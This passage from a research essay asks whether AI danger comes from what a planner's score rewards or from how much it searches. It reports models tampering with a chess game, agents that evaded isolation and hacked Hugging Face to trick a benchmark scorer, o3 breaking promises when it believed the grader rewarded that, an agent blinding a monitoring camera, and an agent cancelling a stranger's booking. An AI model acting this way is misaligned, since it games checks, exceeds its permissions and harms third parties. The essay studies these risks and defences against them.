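The argument's conclusion need not apply to a planner if one of its assumptions fails. An agent that has only ever seen chess boards probably strongly favors the hypothesis that winning at chess produces reward, because that is much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer and its memory. A short horizon makes experiments less worthwhile, since a one-day test takes up half of a two-day horizon but only 1% of a 100-day one. There may also be a theoretical reason why an agent sealed in a box cannot reach its reward system before the episode ends.

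Some critics dispute that advanced agents will try to maximise reward. They argue that reward shapes an agent's behaviour during training without becoming its goal, just as people learn from dopamine but don't usually devote their lives to getting more of it. Cohen answers that people are a poor comparison because they also have innate drives. He adds that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward deliberately. For example, an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what produces reward in each game and then do it.

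This is a good reason to expect capable agents to learn from reward, but a weaker reason to expect them to tamper with it. Someone playing a new video game also works out how to score points, but seldom tries to edit the score in the computer's memory. The critics' objection is weak for the planner in the table, because its program ranks plans by predicted reward, but stronger for a policy like Dreamer's, which doesn't compare predicted rewards at run time.

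Changing how the planner uses its reward function prevents one kind of tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when an agent benefits from interfering with its reward process. A shorter account, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, explains a design called current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. In simplified notation, the two ways of scoring a plan are

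$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_t R_t(s_t), \qquad \text{current-RF: } \sum_t R_{\text{now}}(s_t).$$

$R_t$ is the reward function the system will use at time $t$, and $R_{\text{now}}$ is the one it uses today. Suppose a factory robot earns a point for each correctly assembled part and could rewrite its reward function to give itself a million points. Ordinary scoring uses $R_t$, so it ranks the rewrite first. Current-RF scoring uses $R_{\text{now}}$, so it counts the parts the robot would assemble after the rewrite, and the change brings no benefit.

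Putting a card in front of the camera defeats this design because it changes the input and leaves the reward function alone. Cohen argues that Everitt and colleagues' solution to input tampering requires the agent to know its environment in advance, and nobody can write down a complete model of the real world. He also thinks the rewriting problem is largely imaginary for planners. If a planner's reward function is known and its world model does not represent that function as changeable by actions, none of the futures it predicts will include a rewrite.

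### Competence without a goal

The three premises concern systems that rank options by consequences. Some researchers expect any sufficiently capable system to rank them this way. Wentworth's character in Raemon's post argues that efficient methods for achieving goals tend to approximate consequentialism, because it is simple and effective. Yudkowsky compares this to driving. A system trained to drive red cars well will probably be able to drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted that.

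*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, questions the inference from competence to goals. Shah compares two programs that play perfect noughts and crosses. One searches through the possible games, and the other looks up each move in a table. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The search program still plays perfectly, while the lookup program loses to almost anyone. Equal competence therefore doesn't imply an equal tendency to pursue the goal in new situations. Shah warns that people may describe an AI as pursuing a goal only because they don't understand how it works, and then infer that it will gather power.

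Coherence does not imply a dangerous goal either. Karnofsky's remark about Google Maps applies to the table too, because a utility function that gives a point for each listed move would fit its behaviour. Money and computing power would not help the table earn those points, so this utility function creates no instrumental subgoals. Shah also notes that choosing the highest-scoring action is not always goal-directed. A program that picks actions beginning with the letter A searches over actions and scores them, but we would not expect it to resist being switched off.

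Watching a system may not show which goal it has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its examples is a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it runs. Moving randomly is as good as the best strategy for reaching the black hole, so the mouse's behaviour can't show whether it was trying to get there. The paper also points out that the goal of winning a tennis match is hard to distinguish from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. These problems are less serious for a planner whose engineers can read its scoring function than for a policy whose goals they have to infer.

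Shah accepted that an AI with a slightly wrong goal could be very dangerous. A commenter argued that this danger could arise even if intelligence doesn't produce goals by itself, because people will want agents that are better than humans at achieving goals, and others will build their own to compete with them or defend against them. Shah agreed, but thought there were possible solutions besides working out how to align a goal-directed AI.

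## Whether more search adds risk whatever is being scored

The argument from consequences implies that if a score gives harmful plans no advantage, searching longer will not make them more likely to be chosen. But a long search can also cause harm in ways that have little to do with what the score rewards.

### The case for quantity

A long search can give a system abilities that nobody saw in testing. James Tillman, in an essay for Forethought (2026), a group that studies rapid AI progress, calls the underlying effect compute extrapolation. A system extrapolates if its performance keeps improving when it spends more than $N$ computation on a task at run time, where $N$ is a level such that 99% of all training computation went to tasks that used no more than $N$ each. AlphaGo Zero had about 0.4 seconds per move in training and about a minute in a tournament. Tillman concludes that extra search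 kept improving its play up to at least 100 times the computation it used per move in training.

Language models seem to have gained a similar ability more recently. Tillman describes an experiment by Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) on competition mathematics, in which a model wrote up to about 24,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem during training. With ordinary training, its score levelled off at about 30% near that limit. In another version, a program regularly deleted all but the latest part of the model's reasoning and let it continue. That version was still improving at 128,000 tokens, where it scored about 35%.

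A safety test at one search budget can miss what the same model could do with a larger one. Tillman expects that evaluators will eventually be able to rule out dangerous abilities only below some level of spending. This problem arises under any kind of score. For example, a search for code that passes a list of tests could produce a working cyberweapon for a user who asked for one. That danger comes from the user's aim, so it isn't goal-directed risk, but more search still increases it.

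Some searches also try their candidates in the real world. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 damages a customer's database. An agent that makes 10,000 attempts on the real system would cause about ten accidents on average, whichever attempt it reports as the best, while a planner could make the same attempts in a simulator without damaging anything.

The scoring hypothesis has the most difficulty with candidates that interfere with the scorer. A test suite, for example, runs the programs it grades, so a program that altered the recorded results would pass. Even if such programs are very rare, a long enough search will probably find one. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) makes the related point that when more people run the same randomised tree search, it becomes more likely that one run solves the task, and also that one exploits a loophole and violates a critical constraint.

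A score meant to measure a text's features can end up rewarding an effect on the world if there are enough candidates and they can affect the scorer. Running the scorer on a separate machine makes this harder, and drafting fewer candidates makes it less likely.

### Two players in one chess game

The table sorts four systems by how much they search and by what their scores depend on. It also gives the main failure in their tests.

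| | Score depends on the text | Score depends on consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Little search | PaLM-540B, voting among 40 answers: wrong answers in mathematics | o1-preview, told to beat a chess engine: tampering with the game |
| Much search | Phi-3-Mini, best of 8,192 answers: lower accuracy with a weak scorer | Stockfish, 70 million positions per second: nothing worse than a bad move |

In the left column, the worst result of searching about 200 times as many candidates was over-optimisation, which produced wrong answers. In the right column, the system that searched more was the harmless one.

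In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told language models with computer access to win against the chess engine Stockfish. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, often tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. Stockfish examined vast numbers of predicted positions but only moved pieces. Its model covers only the board, whereas a language model also contains the information that a chess program runs on a computer and that a user with access can change things there.

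A chain of thought that considered a hundred ideas would contain far fewer candidates than Stockfish examines in a millisecond. The gap is much smaller when measured in arithmetic operations, because a large language model performs billions of them for each word. The comparison therefore depends a lot on how one measures search.

The experiment also partly supports the view that the amount of search matters. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not write a long chain of thought before acting, cheated only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The models that reasoned more at run time cheated more readily. However, developers had also trained those models differently, with a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which rewards any route to success that the checker accepts.

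Placing o1-preview in the right-hand column is an inference, because nobody can read its scorer the way an engineer can read Stockfish's. The basis for the inference is that tampering was useful only for its effect on the result. WebDreamer, a web planner that compares a few clicks by the pages it predicts they will lead to, belongs in the same cell, but systems in the same cell can differ greatly in what they could damage. WebDreamer had a different task from o1-preview and lacked its opportunities to tamper, and its tests measured only how often it finished a task.

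### A break-in by agents that write text

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They read messages the agents had exchanged and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought.

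OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and shared more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick it, and less to steal answers.

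These agents were language models that wrote text and issued commands. They had no separate planner and no component labelled as a world model, so an architecture diagram would have given little warning. But their written reasoning contains predictions about the scorer and plans that depend on those predictions. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a success that came from cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent much of their effort trying to get past it.

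This partly fits the view that risk depends on the score, since the agents had a target, reasoned about what would make the scorer register success, and acted on the world to bring that about. But the amount of search also mattered. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and together they reached technical milestones that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of success to gather information for the others. The agents were searching by trial in the real world, where failed attempts also have effects.

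The tasks themselves also favored cheating. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route. Every honest attempt at such a task fails, so the only passing attempts that further search can find are cheats. On a solvable task, extra search might have found the honest solution first.

Greenblatt (2026), a short summary with the same title, mentions a natural comparison of budgets. The agent that set up the main message board passed its work to another agent, which had the same task but a larger budget. The second agent became a leading organiser and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. This suggests that more run-time computation can turn the same task into a larger project. But the second agent also arrived about ten hours later and inherited its predecessor's notes and a board full of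 potential helpers, so the budget may not explain the difference.

This evidence has other limits. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, found that it made mistakes, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher told them that the agents had learned in training to work with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many followed requests from the board.

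### Reward-seeking and training

The chess cheats and the Hugging Face agents both raise the possibility that training had taught models to think about their scorers. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. A model hacks its reward if it scores well by doing something its designers did not intend, and seeks reward if it reasons about what would score well and acts accordingly. A model could notice a way to fake a test result but do the work honestly because it concludes that a grader would probably catch the fake. It would then be seeking reward without hacking it, and its output would look exactly like that of a model that never thought about the grader.

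In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader, because behaviour alone cannot separate these two models. They trained two copies of the model further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

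They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise: grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, Højmark and colleagues found that the model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Its sensitivity to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86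 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

The comparison within each row is the most useful for the question of search. The two copies started from the same model and faced the same task, but a different belief about the score raised how often the late version broke its promise from 9% to 87%. The comparison between rows is harder to interpret because the late version may also have done more reasoning at run time. Reinforcement learning often lengthens a model's chain of thought as well as changing what the model aims for.

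The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One explanation could be the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that enough diversity lets it dominate even if it starts out very rare.

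Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own special trick. Training strengthens each trick on only 1% of the tasks. Working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them, so training strengthens that habit much more often. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common in training. It similarly predicts that, with total computation fixed, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

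*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to track such traits. In a simple form,

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z).$$

$T$ is the share of outputs that have the trait. For each output, $z$ is 1 if it has the trait and 0 if not, and $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies the output's probability. If 10% of a model's outputs discuss the grader and training makes these 1.5 times as likely, their share rises to 15%, and the covariance of $w$ and $z$ is 0.05.

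A trait can spread without causing higher reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports a toy experiment in which reward depended only on the quality of an action, and a trait was correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. It could not spread if no action had it to begin with.

The same equation describes a best-of-n search if $w$ is the probability that the search returns an output divided by the probability that the policy alone does. In the earlier supplier example, choosing the best of ten plans by predicted delivery raised the share of password plans from 2% to 18%, so $w$ was about 9 for those plans. With the grammar score, $w$ was 1. More search pushes $w$ further from 1, but the covariance determines whether harmful plans become more or less common. If they tend to score lower than others, more search makes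 them rarer.

The equation does not cover harm from candidates that the search tries out and rejects. But for a search that carries out only the winning candidate, it is a fairly exact version of the scoring hypothesis, and the amount of search still has a large role in it.

### More thinking in robot planners

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) măsured the danger of plans directly in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. They gave 23 language models written planning tasks for robots, such as putting down a knife when a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal but endangers the child, so a safe plan puts it in a drawer. The task description mentioned the child but did not say which actions were dangerous. A program checked every plan against fixed rules.

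On 1,044 difficult tasks, GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting produced a working plan for 99.5%, and 81.4% of those plans were also safe. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in its thinking mode produced a working plan for 99.3%, but only 56.7% of those plans were safe. The two models succeeded about equally often and both reason at length before answering, so neither planning skill nor the presence of run-time reasoning determined how safe their plans were.

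Larger models were not much better at avoiding danger either. Among 18 open models with between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size was associated with about 27 more percentage points of working plans but only 4.5 more points of plans that avoided danger. Zhang and colleagues counted a plan as avoiding danger whether or not the robot could carry it out. Three commercial reasoning models avoided danger more often than any open model, but their developers disclose too little about training to show why.

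Zhang and colleagues also compared thinking and non-thinking versions of three models. The table shows how thinking changed the share of tasks with each result, in percentage points. The last column is the first minus the second.

| Model | Working plans | Working and safe plans | Working but dangerous plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | +47.8 | +37.4 | +10.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | −9.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
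| Qwen3-Next-80B | −21.8 | −12.5 | −9.3 |

With thinking, about 57% of DeepSeek's working plans avoided danger, compared with 37% without it. But so many more of its plans worked that the share of all tasks with a working but dangerous plan rose from about 33% to 43%. Whether more run-time computation made this planner safer therefore depends on whether one counts danger per working plan or per task. Danger per working plan is the relevant measure for a factory that would have thrown away the broken plans, but someone who gives a household robot every task on the list should count danger per task.

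Thinking made both Qwen models worse at planning, and they produced fewer dangerous working plans because they produced fewer working plans overall. The Qwen results may also reflect differences in training, since the paper describes those models as instruction-tuned and thinking variants. DeepSeek therefore provides the best evidence here about run-time computation itself, but it is only one model.

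Leaving a knife within a child's reach resembles the cart breaking the vase, because the goal did not mention the harm and the planner did not account for it. Nothing suggests that these planners were aiming for harm. More search adds this kind of risk when it makes a system competent enough to carry out plans whose side effects it still overlooks. This supports the quantity hypothesis, although it concerns accidents rather than goal-directed risk.

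### Changing only the scorer

The systems compared so far differ in too many ways to show whether the score or the amount of search made them dangerous. Stockfish and o1-preview had different training, different tools and different permissions. The Hugging Face agents worked for days on tasks that were often impossible, with OpenAI's usual filters against hacking switched off for the test. A longer task also gives an agent more opportunities to do harm, even if the probability of harm at each step stays the same.

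A clean test would fix the model, the candidates and the budget, and change only the scorer. One scorer would grade the writing, and the other would grade the predicted chance of delivery. A single policy would draft 1,000 plans for each of 500 simulated purchasing problems like the late supplier. Reviewers who do not know how the plans will score would then mark those that deceive somebody, use access that nobody granted, or interfere with oversight. For each problem, the test would draw $n$ plans at random, have both scorers grade the same $n$, and record how often each scorer's highest-scoring plan is a marked one.

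Call the share of marked winners $h_{\text{text}}(n)$ for the writing score and $h_{\text{cons}}(n)$ for the delivery score. With one candidate there is nothing to choose between, so the two shares must start out equal. What matters is how

$$D(n) = h_{\text{cons}}(n) - h_{\text{text}}(n)$$

changes as $n$ grows to 10, 100 and 1,000. If quantity adds risk whatever the score, both shares should rise and $D$ should stay small. If the score is what matters, the writing share should stay nearly flat while $D$ grows. Both shares could also rise at different rates, which would put a number on each hypothesis.

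With 500 problems, the test could detect a difference like the one in the invented table of password plans. If 2% of plans carry a mark at $n = 1$, the sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points, so a rise to 18% would be clear.

Predicting a delivery takes more computation than grading a paragraph, so the writing scorer should grade each plan several times to use the same budget. The two scorers should also be about equally accurate at their own tasks, because a noisy scorer selects plans almost at random and would look safe. If marked plans are longer or better written than the rest, the researchers should repeat the test on plans of similar length and writing quality. To measure how much the scope of the world model matters, a third scorer could predict delivery with a model that leaves out the supplier's staff and computers.

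A fixed set of plans makes the comparison fair, but it excludes searches that use early scores to decide what to try next. A second experiment could use each scorer to guide several rounds of revision, with the same number of model calls for each. The candidates would then differ between scorers, so the experiment would test the whole search and not just the final choice.

Neither version works for a reasoning model that compares ideas within its own text, because researchers cannot swap its scorer. They could instead combine two existing methods by varying what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and how long it can reason. Running both of that study's late o3 copies with short and long reasoning limits would show whether the 78-point gap grows with run-time computation. If the gap were just as large when the model could reason for only a sentence or two,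 training would probably have built the preference into the policy, and limiting run-time search would do little about it.

### Regulating the length of autonomous action

Regulators cannot wait for such experiments, and many existing rules use computation as a stand-in for danger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Osogami argues that such a threshold misses agents that gain much of their ability from computation at run time.

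Osogami believes that adding a limit on run-time computation would not solve the problem. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with run-time computation than about how it grows with training, and the relationship varies with the method, the model and the difficulty of the task. People can split a search among many copies of an agent. An agent can also store the results of one search and reuse them in another, which makes it unclear where a run begins and ends. If an agent keeps learning from its own searches, there is no clear line between training and use.

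Osogami proposes limiting how long an agent may act without human involvement. In the simplest version, if experience has shown that sequences of up to $T - 1$ actions carry very low risk, regulators treat sequences of up to $T$ actions as low risk and allow them. The limit applies to actions because developers can count them, while nobody can observe every state of the world they affect. Osogami assumes that single actions are harmless in normal conditions, because developers can identify the harmful ones and remove them. The danger comes from sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions.

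This rule limits control but not selection. A system that compares a million plans and shows one to a person has taken only one action, even if the plan is dangerous. The rule would still stop the system from carrying out a long plan unsupervised, whatever its scorer rewards, which is useful when nobody can inspect the scorer.

Experience can support only weak guarantees, though. If 30,000 independent sequences pass without a disaster, a regulator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. That rate would be far too high for the catastrophes that worry Osogami, including human extinction, and even that estimate would be unreliable if agents behaved differently when observed.

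Counting actions per agent would also have missed much of what happened at Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents built on each other's work. Regulators would have to count a cooperating group's actions together, but OpenAI had intended those agents to have no contact. A single action can also start a long sequence if it launches a program that keeps running.

In the robot tasks, a short limit can also rule out the safe plan. A typical task took about five actions, and the safe plan usually needed one more than the dangerous plan. In Zhang and colleagues' simplified knife example, leaving the knife on the table takes two actions and shutting it in a drawer takes four. A robot that had to finish within three actions could choose only the dangerous plan. Under Osogami's rule, the robot could stop after three actions and ask a person to approve the fourth. The rule is therefore safer if the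 agent pauses at the limit than if it has to finish within it.

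## Predictors with no stake in outcomes and planners with an open world model

Limiting the number of actions does not change how a system scores its options. Some researchers have proposed two nearly opposite ways to change the scoring. One is to build powerful predictors whose training never rewards a prediction for its effects. The other is to let the system plan toward outcomes but keep its world model and objective in separate parts that engineers can inspect and restrict.

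### Training that ignores effects

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's organisation. Its core is a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement $y$ and some context $x$ and returns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. Training pushes this toward

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

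where $P_0$ is a broad set of starting beliefs and $D_n$ is a fixed collection of $n$ observations. This is the probability that an ideal reasoner would give after seeing the data.

Most of the data records what people have said. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The dataset records only that the company made the statement, and the Predictor must infer from all the evidence whether the product is safe. The aim is a system that explains human claims and goals without imitating them.

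The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that nothing in the training process may reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers cause, or would be expected to cause, after release. A developer would break this rule even by saving 20 versions and keeping the one whose published forecasts came closest to later events, because a version can also do well by influencing those events.

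The Predictor may still learn about effects. It should assign an 80% probability when asked whether a false threat would get the supplier's parts delivered by Friday, but its training gives it no incentive to get the threat sent. It supplies the probabilities $P$ in the formula for a consequence-based score but has no values $U$.

The design can also use a lot of run-time computation. A second network, the Explainer, proposes sets of possible explanations, and the Predictor averages its answer over them. Bengio and colleagues expect extra computation to bring the answer closer to $P_n$. If they are right, more run-time computation would make the system more accurate without making it better at steering.

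### A bank run with two accurate forecasts

When a forecast can make itself true, like the one about the supplier's parts, more than one forecast may be accurate. Suppose a sound bank has a 5% chance of a run this week, and publishing a forecast below 50% wouldn't change that. Publishing a forecast of 50% or more would make depositors rush to withdraw their money, raising the chance of a run to 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would then both be accurate.

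| Published chance of a run | Real chance after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.0700 |
| 60% | 99% | 0.1620 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

Forecasts of a 5% and a 99% chance of a bank run can both be accurate, because publishing the forecast changes how likely the run is. But a forecaster rewarded for low error after publication does best by publishing 99%, because a near-certain run is easier to predict than one with a 5% chance of happening that week. It would learn to ruin the bank even though it is rewarded only for accuracy.

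Bengio and colleagues reply by treating publication as an action. The Predictor learns to estimate the chance of a run if the system publishes 5%, if it publishes 99%, and so on. Each of these questions has one right answer, so the training target is not ambiguous. An ordinary program around the Predictor, called the scaffold, then looks for a forecast $q$ that satisfies

$$q = Q(y \mid x, \text{publish } q).$$

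When several forecasts qualify, the scaffold has to choose by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted chance of harm, which here is 5%.

The system as a whole therefore still chooses based on consequences, but the rule for choosing is written in readable code. A regulator can dispute a rule that prefers calm markets, which would be much harder if the preference were hidden in a network's parameters. But whoever writes that rule has real influence when many people act on the forecasts.

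Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once published. Suppose a road has an 80% chance of a traffic jam, but a forecast of 50% or more persuades enough drivers to avoid it that the chance falls to 10%. The scaffold can then release the forecast with the smallest error, which is just under 50% and about 30 points too low. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design and suggests making predictions about an imagined world that the AI does not affect. The AI then gains nothing by influencing an election through its forecast, but its road forecast would be 80%, which is 70 points too high once drivers read it.

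In other cases, almost any forecast is accurate. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%. A forecaster could push the number toward 5 using only correct forecasts, by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above.

Their formal definition of consequence-invariance rules this out by symmetry. If swapping up and down leaves the starting beliefs unchanged, an invariant predictor must give mirror-image forecasts on the two sides of zero. Forecasting "75% up" at both 3 and −3 breaks that condition. But an invariant predictor can still push the number toward zero from both sides, so the definition does not prevent every kind of steering. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry only of the training process, because a real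 network will make some lopsided errors.

### The guardrail and the safety bound

Before the scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the harm it might do. Designers first name a harmful event $H$. The guardrail then compares releasing the answer with withholding it:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

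It blocks the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a chosen threshold. If $H$ is a run on the bank, publishing 99% gives a $\Delta$ of about 7.5, while publishing 5% gives zero. A threshold of 0.5 would block any forecast that raised the chance of a run from 5% to 8%.

Small increases can still add up. If ten releases each raised the log-odds by 0.4, all ten would pass, and together they could raise the chance of a run from 5% to 74%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the whole series of releases would be acceptable if the Predictor were perfect. Anyone who deploys the system would have to check this assumption for the harm in question.

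The guardrail is only as good as the Predictor, and training might produce a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm. The main theorem bounds the probability of this:

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To define $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by their overall distance from the ideal answers. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the network's parameters are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If the largest share is one in a trillion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion.

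The theorem follows almost immediately from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and it would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users for all of them to be severely harmed. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000.

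The figure is a poor guide to how networks fail, though Bengio and colleagues offer it only as an illustration and the theorem does not assume independence. A Predictor that had learned to underestimate emotional dependence could make all 10,000 mistakes for a single reason. In Sandmann and colleagues' chess network, a general preference for safe moves seems to have led to wrong answers on thousands of puzzles. Consequence-invariant training usefully removes one reason for such a bias to favour harm, but nobody has measured how rare harmful biases are without it.

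Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. They specify what converting raw text into observations must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. No one can compute $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by training many Predictors and finding dangerous ones among them, but finding none would not prove the claim.

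The bound also does not cover deliberate misuse, hostile queries, harm from several Predictors interacting, or mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It assumes that nobody has chosen the data to make the ideal answers harmful.

### An honest predictor inside an agent

The guarantees concern goals that arise within the Predictor, but Bengio and colleagues say that people can still use it as part of an agent. Tallinn's objection to Karnofsky's tool also applies, because a short program can query the Predictor about each possible action, supply its own values $U$ and carry out the highest-scoring action. The result is world-state planning with an honest world model. If $U$ counts only deliveries by Friday, the planner sends the false threat because the Predictor correctly gives it the highest chance of producing a delivery by then.

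Lu and Bengio propose using the Predictor to supervise such planners. For example, when an agent plans to install a software patch, the Predictor estimates the chance that the patch fixes the fault, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness. A separate layer compares these estimates with limits that people have set and can allow the action, block it or ask for human approval.

Someone still has to define what counts as harm. Lu and Bengio cite ABC News reports about an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the first person in the queue, which moved its user to third, and it could not undo the cancellation. A guardrail that checked only for injury or financial loss might not have blocked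 this. Lu and Bengio would therefore add ordinary controls, such as permissions and independent checks, in case the Predictor misses something.

A planner is also more likely than a person asking questions to run into the Predictor's errors. If the planner compares thousands of actions and takes the most effective one that passes the guardrail, it is more likely to pick an action whose harm the Predictor underestimates, as with the safety filters in best-of-n. This can happen even if the planner does not intend to deceive the guardrail. The bound does not cover the agents that people build around the Predictor.

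### Approval before the outcome

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, applies a related idea to agents that learn by acting. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to stop agents from learning harmful plans of several steps even when nobody can recognise the plan as harmful. An ordinary agent learns to choose action $a_i$ for its own reward and everything that follows, while a MONA agent gets credit only for the current step:

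$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots, \qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + A_i.$$

$A_i$ is an overseer's approval of the action. The overseer judges how useful the action will be later without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look worthwhile to the overseer.

Consequences still affect the score in MONA, because the overseer's approval is a forecast of them. The score reflects the consequences the overseer can foresee instead of the real ones, so a strategy that works for reasons the overseer does not understand earns no higher score.

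Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small settings. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code performed badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With the same feedback, MONA training led to a lower measured reward but better code.

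In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way stopped mentioning nationality but encoded it in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's decisions became much less accurate, while the MONA model's accuracy stayed the same.

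In the last setting, an agent on a grid is supposed to push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. If it blocks the camera, it can push in a second box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original project's data that an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while a MONA agent with perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

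Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval from small trained models. The best of these agents did not cheat either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, mostly because it failed at the task. This shows that a lack of cheating can be a sign of incompetence. Longer training might help, since the agent had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

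Whether the agent cheated depended on how the overseer formed its approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried letting a frozen copy of the model finish each application and basing approval on the result. The cheating came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy. They warn that a very good forecaster could cause the same problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how useful a summary would be, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why.

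The same warning applies to using something like the Scientist AI Predictor as the overseer. If it estimates only how much reward an action will bring, an accurate estimate includes any reward from cheating, so it would also have to estimate whether the action involves cheating.

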